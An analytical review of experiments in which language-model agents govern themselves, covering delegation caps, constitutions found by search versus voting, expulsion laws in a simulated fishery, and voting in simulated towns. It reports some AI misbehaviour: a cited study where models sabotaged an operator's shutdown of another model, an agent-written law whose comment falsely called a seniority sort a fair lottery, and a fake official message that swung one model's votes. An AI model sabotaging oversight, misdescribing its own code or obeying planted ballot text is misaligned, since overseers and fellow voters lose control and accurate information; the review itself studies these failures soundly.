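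Their conclusion relies on holders choosing delegates at random, and those who choose by record would be harder to exploit. But agents may also choose carelessly. In the Minecraft experiment, most agents first contacted whoever was listed first in the directory, so an attacker might need only one account with a name that puts it at the top. Known delegates can be risky too. Xia and colleagues note the danger of governance takeovers in networks such as Steem and TRON, where token holders elect the operators who run the network.

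### Limiting a delegate's power

A cap on the votes each delegate holds addresses the problem shown in Kahng's proof. The cap has to include votes passed along a chain, or a delegate could collect extra votes through intermediaries. It also has to apply to each owner's agents combined, or an owner could split the votes among them. Neither measure helps if different owners' delegates run on the same model. As the table of 99 voters shows, nine delegates who each stay within a cap of 11 votes are no better than one if they always agree.

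Split delegation lets a voter divide its vote among several delegates. Suppose all 99 voters divide their votes equally among the same three delegates, who are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently. The group is then right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if everyone delegates to just one of them. Voters could instead each nominate several possible delegates and let a program choose among them so that nobody collects too many votes. Kahng and colleagues cite work by Gölz and others in which this method greatly reduced the number of votes held by the most powerful delegate. But the method gives the program's operator some control over who holds power.

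An expiry date ends delegations that nobody renews, as it did with Event Horizon's in the Arbitrum DAO. Expiry might be only a formality for agents, because they can renew every delegation automatically. The group could require the agent's principal to approve each renewal, or require the agent to check the delegate's record first.

A public delegation graph lets everyone see how many votes each delegate holds. It should also list each agent's owner and base model, because voting power can be concentrated in one owner or model even without delegation. Delegators need to see how their delegates voted to decide whether to recall their votes, so the group has to publish delegates' ballots after the count. It can still keep direct voters' ballots secret. But a public graph also shows attackers which agents are worth bribing or hacking, so it works best with a cap on how many votes each delegate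 can hold.

A group could also forbid agents from passing on votes they have received. Each agent would then know who casts its vote, there would be no cycles, and Sales could not move Marketing's vote without Marketing's consent. Sales could still tell Marketing that it trusts Finance, and Marketing could then give its vote to Finance directly.

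## Do agents write better rules by voting than a designer finds by search?

Voting rules and delegation decide which proposals pass, but the resulting rules can be no better than the proposals. Agents can propose amendments and vote on them while they work or play. Alternatively, a designer can have a program test many constitutions in a simulation beforehand and impose the best one. *Internal vs. External* compares the two methods, using a search technique that its three researchers had helped develop a few months earlier.

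### How the search works

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Three of them had to bring 150 units of wood to a shelter, and the other three 120 units of stone and 30 gems to a market. Each agent saw only the squares around it. It could move, gather, deposit, send messages, give resources away, steal or attack. Every ten turns an "overseer" program removed the agent that had deposited the least, so an agent could survive either by working or by harming a rival.

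The researchers rated each game with a stability score:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C.

P is the share of the two projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C measures how often agents attacked or stole. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the score S cannot fall below zero. The overseer removes four of the six agents, so V is at most one third and S is at most 0.6.

The search started from a constitution with instructions to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. A language model read the constitution and its score and wrote a new version, which the program tested in two games. Three populations of constitutions developed in parallel for 30 rounds. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each population spread to the next, so a population stuck with mediocre constitutions could gain better ones. Three searches with a single population reached scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536,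 while two searches with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577.

| Constitution | Average score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority, and the first is to immediately deposit any resource the team needs. An agent instructed to be honest spent its turn announcing where it had found the wood it was carrying. Silence helped partly because each message in this game used up a whole turn.

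The comparison shows that trial and error helps, but it doesn't show that search beats a good designer. The three general principles were not written for this game, and nobody tested rules written by a person who had watched a few rounds. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print explains the game without giving the score. It also tells Claude that agents can carry only one resource at a time, although the game set no limit. The search learned from about 180 games.

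### Voting compared with search

*Internal vs. External* used six agents running on gpt-oss-120b, the same model that drove the search. The agents played three games, including a longer version of the grid world, where an agent could send a message and act in the same turn, and a trading game, where agents with private goals exchanged goods.

The third was a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of 40 rounds, every player receives ten tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the six players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 15 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each ends with ten. But a player gets back only a quarter of each token they contribute, so each has an incentive to keep their tokens. A player can also punish another by spending one token to remove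 three of theirs. Every ten rounds, the overseer removes the poorest player.

Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments. The agents voted without debating, and an amendment passed if it received more votes for than against. The remaining groups played under a fixed constitution that the search had evolved from the same blank start. Each method was tested in ten games per setting. The first 90 games compared the methods in the three environments, and another 90 varied the multiplier in the public goods game.

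| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Evolved rules clearly did best in the grid world and in the standard public goods game. Voted rules did better than no constitution in the public goods game, but their lead in the grid world could easily be due to chance. In trading, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers explain that a good trade depends on what the two traders have and want, which a general rule can't capture.

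The comparison favoured the search. The search prompt included the scoring formula, and its rules could be refined in trial games before the ones that counted. The agents had to write their rules during the game, and nobody told them the formula. The researchers also used the evolved constitution that scored highest over the ten test games, while the voting average includes every constitution the agents wrote. In the 80-turn grid world, the overseer removed all six agents by turn 60, so none were left to vote in the later amendment rounds.

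### Why the order reverses

The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three rules. Agents must contribute all ten tokens every round, spend one token punishing a player who contributed less, and announce each round that they will contribute fully. With a multiplier of 0.75, full contribution makes everyone poorer, because each player puts in ten tokens and gets back 7.5.

The evolved rules score about the same at every multiplier. The score compares players' wealth with what full contribution would earn at that multiplier, and these agents nearly always contribute fully. The evolved rules fall from first place to last because the other groups' scores rise.

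The researchers explain the reversal by saying that voting agents see the new multiplier and write rules to suit it, while fixed rules can't adapt. The published scores suggest a different explanation. The appendix lists C, the share of all tokens that players spend on punishment, as zero in every public goods game, but the scores add up only if agents did punish one another. With a multiplier of 0.75 and no constitution, average productivity was 0.838 and survival was one third, which should give a score of 0.519. The actual average was 0.513, so C was about 0.03, or 72 of the 2,400 tokens in a full game.

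Each token spent on punishment also destroys three of the target's, for a total loss of four. After accounting for this loss, the players' contributions can be calculated from their remaining wealth. The method can be checked at a multiplier of 1.0, where contributing doesn't change total wealth and only punishment can lower productivity. At that multiplier, the scores and the players' wealth both imply that groups without a constitution spent about 58 tokens on punishment.

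| Rules | Share of tokens contributed, multiplier 1.5 | Share contributed, multiplier 0.75 | Tokens spent on punishment, multiplier 1.5 | Tokens spent on punishment, multiplier 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1% | 55 | 72 |
| Voted | 34% | 35% | 20 | 16 |
| Evolved | 97% | 97% | 3 | 1 |

Agents without a constitution cut their contributions almost to nothing when contributing stopped being profitable, while voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens whether or not it was profitable. At 0.75, voting groups beat the evolved rules because they put about a third of their tokens into a losing pool instead of nearly all of them. They beat the groups without a constitution because they punished one another much less. Individual voting groups may have adapted their rules, but on average voting did not make contributions follow the incentives.

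A fixed rule can also respond to a change if it contains a condition, such as "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, and otherwise nothing". Nothing in the search favored such a rule, because all its trial games used a multiplier of 1.5. Running the search on games with several multipliers would show whether the weakness comes from fixing the rules or from testing them in only one setting.

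### Why did no group vote for punishment?

None of the 30 voting groups proposed a rule under which agents pay to punish one another. *Internal vs. External* attributes this to self-governing groups' reluctance to punish their own members, and argues that the missing rule explains much of the gap between voting and search.

The evidence for reluctance to punish is weak. Only the ten public goods games had a punishment action, and 29 of the 30 final constitutions contained some penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The groups were willing to penalise members, but they expected the overseer or the software to do it. Neither did, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to obey. Agents also punished one another without any rule telling them to, though perhaps not to enforce cooperation, since spending one token to take three from a rival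 also helps a player avoid being the poorest.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The search's prompt described the punishment action, with its cost and effect. The prompt that asked agents for amendments did not mention it, although their instructions for playing the game did. The model, gpt-oss-120b, was able to think of such a rule, since it also wrote the evolved constitution. Adding the list of possible actions to the amendment prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

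Models may also prefer gentler measures to punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time. But every model rewarded more than it punished, with at most 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 in an earlier experiment with people. This fits the voted constitutions, half of which redistributed resources, often to those who had fallen behind.

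Punishment may not help language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four. Adding a punishment stage lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20, whereas it raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens. Models of three sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the opposite. Teo calls this pattern unstable and in need of replication. If it holds, a group of such agents would be wise not to let members punish whomever they like. The evolved rule avoids the problem by specifying whom to punish and how much.

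The evolved rule also works only if enough agents carry out its punishments. Among six players, one who keeps all ten tokens while the others contribute gains 7.5, and each punisher takes away three, so at least three of the other five must punish to cancel the gain. They rarely had to, because nearly everyone contributed. The threat may have worked, or the agents may have just followed the instruction to contribute ten tokens. The researchers did not test the constitution without its punishment rule, so it is unclear how much that rule mattered. Agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* could also vote on laws that exile a member, which the next section discusses.

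### What six agents on one model can show

Ten games per method are enough to show that this evolved constitution reliably beats the rules that gpt-oss-120b agents write under these prompts when contributing is worthwhile. They don't show how agents built on another model would vote. The repeated games vary the starting conditions and the model's random choices, but a tendency of the model would appear in all of them. So thirty groups that never propose punishment are much weaker evidence about AI agents in general than thirty such groups built on different models would be.

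The choice of model can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of 20 tokens, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4. A constitution that works for one model might fail for the other, and a mixed group might disagree about which rules it needs.

Groups of six are also too small to show how a larger population would divide into factions, and the overseer kept shrinking them, which left only three players by the last ten rounds of a public goods game. The experiment had no agents representing principals with different interests, so its findings apply best to groups whose members would all gain from the same rules.

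### Rules written by a separate legislature

In a third method, agents write rules that they don't have to live under. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company and three labourers in an isolated town. The company tried to maximise profit, for example by cutting wages or spending less on safety, and the labourers could negotiate, sue, protest or strike. A separate language model served as the legislature. At set intervals it reviewed the lawsuits, especially those that no existing law covered, and could add, change or repeal laws. Other modules judged cases and set penalties.

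The legislature began closing loopholes in the second month of the four-month simulation, and the company then looked for new ones. The labourers' welfare averaged 67.5, compared with 58.8 in a town without law, where the company often split the labourers by offering some of them bonuses. In seven of eight attempts, fewer than two labourers kept protesting. Each average comes from only six runs, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation in the town without law, which was 11.8. That town also had no courts or penalties, so the gain may have come from enforcement and not from the quality of the laws.

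A separate legislature can respond to new problems, as voters can, and it has no stake in the result, but the agents have to trust it. In another version, any ruling or law that favoured the labourers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The labourers then filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of seven, while the company's average rose from 0.8 to 4.3. Making lawsuits expensive also lowered the labourers' welfare, from 74.7 to 69.6, and would deprive the legislature of the cases it learns from. Wang and colleagues did not compare their legislature with agents that vote or with a search, and their welfare measure differs from the stability score, so the three methods can't be ranked from their results.

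### Evolved rules that agents may amend

*Internal vs. External* proposes combining its two methods by evolving a constitution in advance and then letting agents amend it as conditions change. Agents would start with rules that work, and they could drop a rule once it became harmful. For example, with a multiplier of 0.75, every agent would gain from repealing the duty to contribute.

Nobody has tested this combination, and it could fail in two ways. Agents might not repeal harmful rules, since the voting groups kept contributing a third of their tokens when contributing destroyed value. They might also repeal useful rules, because an agent that has to pay for punishment saves a token whenever it is excused and may not notice that the rule keeps the others contributing.

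An experiment could test for both failures by starting groups with the evolved constitution at a multiplier of 1.5 and lowering it to 0.75 halfway through some of the games. The researchers would count the rounds until those groups repeal the duty to contribute, and check whether the other groups leave their rules alone. Forty rounds may be too few to answer the second question, which is one reason a later section looks at societies that run for longer.

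## What makes agents pass or reject a proposed law?

In *Internal vs. External*, none of the voting groups proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Agents in a simulated fishery proposed much harsher laws, including some that expelled members, but voted down nearly all of them. The experimenter varied how scarce the fish were and what the voters saw, which helps explain why agents accept some laws and reject others.

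### The fishery before it had laws

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original simulation, GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can take ten tons a month from a full lake without shrinking the stock. Two other versions use pasture and clean water instead of fish. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for 12 months in eight of 15 runs, while most models used it up within about two months. Without the discussions, agents overused the resource by 22%. The agents could agree on limits but could not enforce them.

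Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Four of eight agents were candidates, with dispositions ranging from altruistic to competitive, and the other four elected one of them by plurality in each cycle. The winner could only recommend a limit, because each agent still chose its own catch. Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more in total. But with truthful GPT-4o agents, groups lasted longest under a permanent leader who cared about the group, averaging 5.8 of six cycles, compared with 4.5 under elected leaders and 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader. Elections therefore helped mainly by protecting groups from bad leaders.

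### Laws written as programs

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, let the fishing agents pass binding laws. After each round, the agents talked and could propose laws written as short Python programs. A law could cap catches, set penalties, move fish between the agents' accounts and a shared treasury, or expel members.

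Software first runs each proposed law on a copy of the current game. If the law breaks a fixed limit, for example by creating fish from nothing, its author sees the error and has two chances to repair it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

Each of the five agents needs seven fish per round, or 35 in total, and the game lasts 12 rounds. An agent that catches too few uses its savings, and it starves if those run out. The game has three levels of scarcity:

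- Under abundance, the lake always holds up to 100 fish, so agents can take 50 per round without reducing the stock.
- Under duress, the lake's capacity falls to 65 and the sustainable catch to 32.5. All five agents can survive, but only if they save some of the early surplus.
- Under fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, which feeds four agents.

Rehm counts a run as a success if it reaches the end and nobody has starved. Expelled agents don't count as starved, so a group that expels four members and feeds the fifth succeeds. Each setting had 40 runs, five on each of eight models, and all the agents in a run used the same model.

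| Scarcity | Rules | Runs that succeeded | Average number of agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | No laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundance | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Duress | No laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Duress | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Fatal | No laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
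| Fatal | Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| Fatal | One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% | 0.47 |

Laws seem to have helped under abundance, but the evidence is weak. Rehm paired each run that had laws with one that did not, using the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in three only the run without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm ran six such tests, which makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for this raises p to .211. Five models did better with laws, two did no better, and Mistral Small 4 did worse.

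Under fatal scarcity, only one of 40 groups with laws succeeded. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, raised this to 11, as did a treasury that started with 100 fish. Either gain would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .006 and .002, respectively, before correction). All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members.

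The treasury held enough fish to save every group. At its lowest level, the lake supplies seven fewer fish per round than five agents need, so covering the gap for all 12 rounds would take 84 fish. But the fish stay in the treasury until the agents pass a law to distribute them, and the agents also fished above the sustainable limit in 57% of rounds. So 29 groups failed even though they had enough fish in reserve.

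The number of successes rose to six when one agent could enact laws alone, but the increase could be due to chance (p = .062). All six came from two of the eight models. These agents enacted an average of 3.3 laws per run, compared with 3.7 under majority voting and 10.6 with extended reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether dictatorship itself works badly or these agents made too few laws.

### Which laws fail at the vote

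The table covers the 2,171 valid proposals that agents made under ordinary majority voting, across the three levels of scarcity.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the expelled members named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

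Rehm concludes that ratification is the bottleneck, since agents often propose expulsions but hardly ever pass them. The pooled pass rate of 1.6% partly reflects good judgement, because a group with plenty of fish should reject expulsions. But the rate was almost the same under fatal scarcity, where two of 118 expulsion laws passed.

Many of those 118 laws were also badly designed. Although a healthy lake could still feed four agents, 91 of the laws would have expelled at least two members at once, often including the law's author. Agents that a preview named for expulsion voted yes 6% of the time, and agents it didn't name voted yes only 18% of the time, so self-interest can't fully explain the low support.

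Self-interest does show in how agents voted on laws they had written. Almost all expulsion laws (98%) state a criterion, such as position in a list, and the program picks the members to expel when it runs, so an author may learn only from the preview that it would be expelled. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own expulsion laws 66% of the time when the preview listed only other members, but 19% of the time when it listed the author.

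One law that named four of the five members, including its author, for removal passed by three votes to two. Three of those four voted for the law. The group was the only one to succeed under fatal scarcity without extra help. A note in the program called the selection a fair lottery, but the code sorted members by how long they had been in the game. Voters saw a summary instead of the code, so they couldn't check how the law chose members.

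Extended reasoning raised the pass rate for every type of law. Under fatal scarcity, groups using extended reasoning passed 47 of 156 expulsion laws, compared with 5 of 147 for groups without it.

### Expulsion now or expulsion later

The live games can't show whether the preview caused the rejections, because the laws differed in other ways too. To test this, Rehm had agents on all eight models vote on altered versions of one law that a group had passed, collecting 2,382 usable ballots. When the stock falls to a set threshold, the original law limits each agent to the catch it needs and expels any agent that couldn't meet its needs.

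In one version, the threshold was just above the current stock, so the law expelled an agent immediately and the preview named that agent. Voters approved this version 8.3% of the time. In another, the threshold was ten fish, far below the current stock, so the dry run changed nothing and the preview showed no effects. Voters approved it 54.7% of the time. Rehm also wrote versions that raised the struggling agent's catch limit instead of expelling it. Voters approved these 60.1% of the time when the effect was immediate and 63.0% when it was delayed. Expulsion therefore lowered approval by about 52 points if it happened at once, but only eight if it might happen later.

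Most voters had noticed the delayed expulsion. Two thirds mentioned it in their written reasons, as did 80% of those who saw the code instead of the summary. The pattern held for every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, one of the eight tested, which rejected nearly every version.

A second run separated the effect of naming the agent from the effect of timing. The table shows how often voters approved each version.

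| Version of the law | Another agent at risk | The voter at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expulsion, no name in the preview | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Immediate expulsion, name in the preview | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Delayed expulsion, no name on the ballot | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Delayed expulsion, name on the ballot | 50.6% | 15.3% |

Delay made the largest difference. Naming an agent mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. Support for a delayed expulsion fell by 38.6 points when the proposal named the voter and by 5.5 points when it named another agent.

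These votes aren't necessarily inconsistent, because an agent could reasonably support expulsion in an emergency and oppose it today. The immediate version certainly expels someone, while the delayed version does so only if the lake is nearly empty. In the live games, agents enacted 66 delayed expulsion laws, and only 24 of them led to an expulsion. Of the 31 laws whose preview had named someone, 28 did.

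The delayed law is still a poor way to save the group. A lake with ten fish can sustain a catch of only five a round, less than one agent needs, so expelling someone at that point is too late unless the survivors have savings. In the live games, all seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds succeeded, but only one of the six that waited until about halfway or later did. These numbers are small, and healthier groups may have acted earlier, so the evidence is only suggestive.

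### A few sentences can reverse the vote

In a separate test of 5,760 ballots, every agent voted on the same law, which would permanently remove one named member. Rehm varied how scarce the fish were, whether the law removed the voter or someone else, and which note, if any, came before the ballot. The next table gives approval rates for six of the 12 conditions.

| Note before the ballot | Removing another agent | Removing the voter | Removing the voter, fatal scarcity |
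|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The lake cannot support too many agents | 56.2% | 20.8% | 47.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires a documented violation and a warning | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Agents should sacrifice themselves for the group | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Agents should put their own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

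Rehm describes the last two notes as a single sentence of framing, but each is four sentences long and nearly tells the agent how to vote. The communal note praises willingness to expel members and promises that the group's survival will reward sacrifice. The self-interest note warns against laws that would remove the reader. Rehm acknowledges that the communal result is an upper bound on the effect of framing. The experiment shows that these models follow such instructions, so whoever writes an agent's prompt can largely decide whether it volunteers to leave.

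Rehm also concludes that due process deters agents more than a peer's possible death. But the law was illegal under the due-process note because it met none of the stated conditions, so many of the agents that rejected it may just have been obeying a rule. It is more worrying that 22.5% still voted to expel another member.

More than 90% of the voters reported an ethical concern under every note. That makes a stated concern a poor predictor of the vote.

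### Votes on proposals that never take effect

No rule took effect in *NomicLaw*, the law-making experiment from the section on voting rules. The agents wrote rules for four invented cases, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Hota and Jokinen measured self-voting, whether agents returned favours, and whose proposals won.

The reciprocity index is the share of opportunities in which an agent votes for someone who voted for it in the previous round. It averaged 0.16 in groups of ten different models and 0.45 in groups of five copies of one model. Agents voting at random would return a particular supporter's vote 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. The agents may have traded votes, especially with copies of themselves. But the index doesn't exclude an agent's votes for itself, which were common in the same-model groups and could have raised those groups'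 scores.

The measure of persuasion is the share of rounds that a model's proposal won. In mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. The differences are too large to be chance, but they don't show that any agent was persuaded, because agents wrote new proposals every round. DeepSeek-R1 may have argued better, or it may have written rules that the others would have preferred anyway.

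Hota and Jokinen also sorted the agents' reasons by theme. Appeals to fairness made up roughly 40% to 60% of the reasons in mixed groups, and often more than 70% of the reasons given for proposals in same-model groups. But they did not check whether the proposals differed in substance, and if two rules are nearly the same, an appeal to fairness can't explain why an agent chose one over the other.

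### Designing the ballot

A dry run on the current state misses effects that a law would have only under other conditions, including expulsions and bugs. One group in the fishery passed a law that topped up poor agents' accounts, but its author forgot to deduct the payments from the treasury. The sandbox accepted the law because nobody was poor at the time, then cancelled the payments whenever they came due. A better preview would also run each law on imagined states, such as a half-empty lake and a nearly empty one, and list who would gain or lose in each.

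The source of the summary matters too. In the live games, one base model wrote the laws, summarised them and voted on them, so a mistake about what a law does could pass through all three steps. Showing voters the code helps only partly. In the replay, it cut approval of delayed expulsion from 74.3% to 35.4%, but it also cut approval of the harmless counterpart from 80.8% to 45.2%, so voters became more reluctant in general without getting much better at telling the two laws apart. A group could instead ask a different model to write the summary and look for members the law would harm.

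The group also has to control what else appears on the ballot. Rehm searched for a message that would change how one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, voted on expelling a member while fish were plentiful. The most effective was a fake official correction claiming that fish were fatally scarce and that the member had agreed to leave and would receive support. Approval rose from three of 40 ballots to 37. Facts about the state of the group should therefore come from a record that no proposer can edit.

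Because polling agents takes little time or money, a group can also test a ballot before using it by giving fresh instances of its agents the same law with its effects described in different ways. If approval changes as much as it did in the replay, the group should treat the result as unreliable and refer the decision to the agents' principals.

### Is refusing to expel a peer a failure?

If a group can't feed five members and does nothing, everyone may die, so an agent that rejects every expulsion protects nobody. Under fatal scarcity, groups with laws ended with an average of 0.45 members, the same as groups without laws.

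But the success measure doesn't count expelled members, so it makes expulsion look better than it is. Groups with extended reasoning succeeded 11 times as often as ordinary voting groups but ended with an average of only 0.82 members. Groups under dictators succeeded six times as often and ended with 0.47. If expelled agents die, many of these successes only replaced starvation with expulsion. Groups with the treasury kept the most members, with an average of 1.40.

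Agents also have good reasons to be reluctant to expel members. Most of the proposed laws expelled more members than a healthy lake required, and a group that readily expels members lets any majority silence its opponents. If three of five departments could vote out the other two departments' agents, they could divide the computing budget among themselves. But agents that always protect one another would be dangerous when a person has a legitimate reason to shut one down. Rehm cites experiments by Potter and colleagues in which models sabotaged an operator's shutdown of another model.

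The agents in the fishery don't seem to have held a firm principle for or against expulsion. They mostly rejected early expulsions, which could still have helped the group survive, but approved the delayed laws. Agents that objected to expelling innocent members would have rejected both, and agents that cared only about the group's survival would have approved the early expulsions. Some voters, however, may have objected only to expulsion outside an emergency.

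A fairer law would first distribute any reserve and then, if the lake still couldn't feed everyone, choose one member by lot to leave. The group could vote on it in the first round, before anyone knew who that would be. A healthy lake could then feed the remaining four. Rehm's replay didn't include such a law, so we don't know whether agents would pass it.

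## What do agents do with a constitution they can amend?

The fishery agents began without laws and had 12 rounds to make some. In other simulations, agents start with a written constitution and can rewrite it over hours or weeks. The effect of their amendments depends on who writes the ballot, who counts the votes and who carries out the result.

### An election in Minecraft

In *Project Sid* (2024), an early example, agents in Minecraft voted on changes to their tax rules but could not put an amendment to the vote themselves. They gave their opinions of the current constitution, and an "election manager", also a language-model agent, turned their suggestions into a numbered list of amendments. After the vote, the election manager decided which amendments had passed, and a "legislator" agent rewrote the constitution to include them.

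These two officials could affect the result more than any voter. If the election manager misread a suggestion, nobody could vote for it, and if the legislator paraphrased an amendment loosely, the constitution would contain a rule that nobody had approved. A group could avoid both problems by letting members put their own wording on the ballot and leaving the count to ordinary software.

An amendment in Project Sid changed the text that agents read, but nothing forced them to follow it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Sid's governance as "soft norms" when comparing it with the paper's own simulation.

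### A town hall that can change the world

Akkil and colleagues at the start-up Emergence AI wanted votes to have consequences. Their simulation puts ten agents in a town with more than 40 locations and runs continuously for 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. To earn them, agents present their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

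Any agent at the town hall can draft a proposal. If it passes, a hidden administrator agent carries it out, for example by amending the constitution, creating a new agent or removing an existing one. Agents can also propose new tools for everyone to use, and can approve a tool based only on its description, before anyone has written its code. The author then attaches the code, a second hidden agent reviews it, and the administrator adds the tool to the town.

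The constitution starts with five articles. They allow agents to amend it, require everyone to vote and to use independent judgement, and make an agent's standing depend on measurable output. They also set up the credit economy and hold an agent responsible for its past actions even if it forks or changes its name.

### Seventy percent of whom?

Akkil and colleagues describe the voting threshold in two ways. In their main text, a proposal goes to "the eligible present population" and passes with 70% approval. The constitution in their appendix requires 70% of all agents to vote in favour, and automatically counts the proposal's author as a supporter. If only five of the ten agents were at the town hall, four could pass a law under the first version, while the second would still require seven votes.

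The records fit the second version. According to a log excerpt from one town, a proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides its author's. Agents in that town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, about what one would expect if voting usually stopped at six.

Neither version specifies whether the 70% threshold counts agents who have died. If it applies to the original ten, a town with three survivors can never pass anything. If it applies only to the living, all three must agree, because two out of three is only 67%. The survivors in one town got a new protocol implemented, which suggests that the dead did not count.

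### Five towns with the same rules

The researchers ran five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Each of four towns used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The next table combines their results with crime totals from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and proposal counts and most of the approval rates from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. The crimes counted are punches, thefts and arson.

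| Town | Agents alive at the end | Proposals | Votes in favour | Articles added | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 58 | 98% | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 26 | 73% | 12 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 10 | 80% | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes cast | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 59 | 63% | 15 | 352 |

Gizmodo presents the approval rates as the share of proposals that passed, but Akkil and colleagues give the same figure for Claude as the share of votes in favour, so the table treats all the rates as shares of votes. The crime total for the mixed town is also uncertain, because Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

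The Claude agents made laws fastest. They ratified twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a reputation system and a requirement that public research claims be testable. The Gemini agents disagreed more often and kept committing crimes until the end. The Grok agents began punching one another within hours and were all dead within four days. They mostly voted in favour of proposals but added nothing to the constitution. A proposal with high approval still fails if too few agents vote, although some of their proposals may have passed without adding an article.

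The GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they didn't do what was necessary to survive. They made two proposals and never voted on either. Their run shows that the model was bad at living in the town, but it provides almost no evidence of how the model would vote.

Each row describes one representative run, the only one per town for which Akkil and colleagues published figures. They ran every town several times and report that its general character stayed the same while the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. The project's documentation, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, lists newer models for a second season, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4.

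### Is 98% approval a consensus?

Emergence AI calls the Claude town's voting a "rubber-stamp dynamic", and the vote totals support this more strongly than the approval rate alone. If 98% of the 332 votes were in favour, at most eight were not. A proposal needs votes from seven of the ten agents to pass, so defeating one takes four opponents. Opposition could therefore have defeated at most two of the 58 proposals made in 15 days.

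The totals also show that fewer proposals passed than the approval rate implies. Each proposal needed six votes in favour to pass, so the roughly 325 cast could have passed at most 54 of the 58. At least two proposals must therefore have failed or stayed open because too few agents voted, not because agents opposed them.

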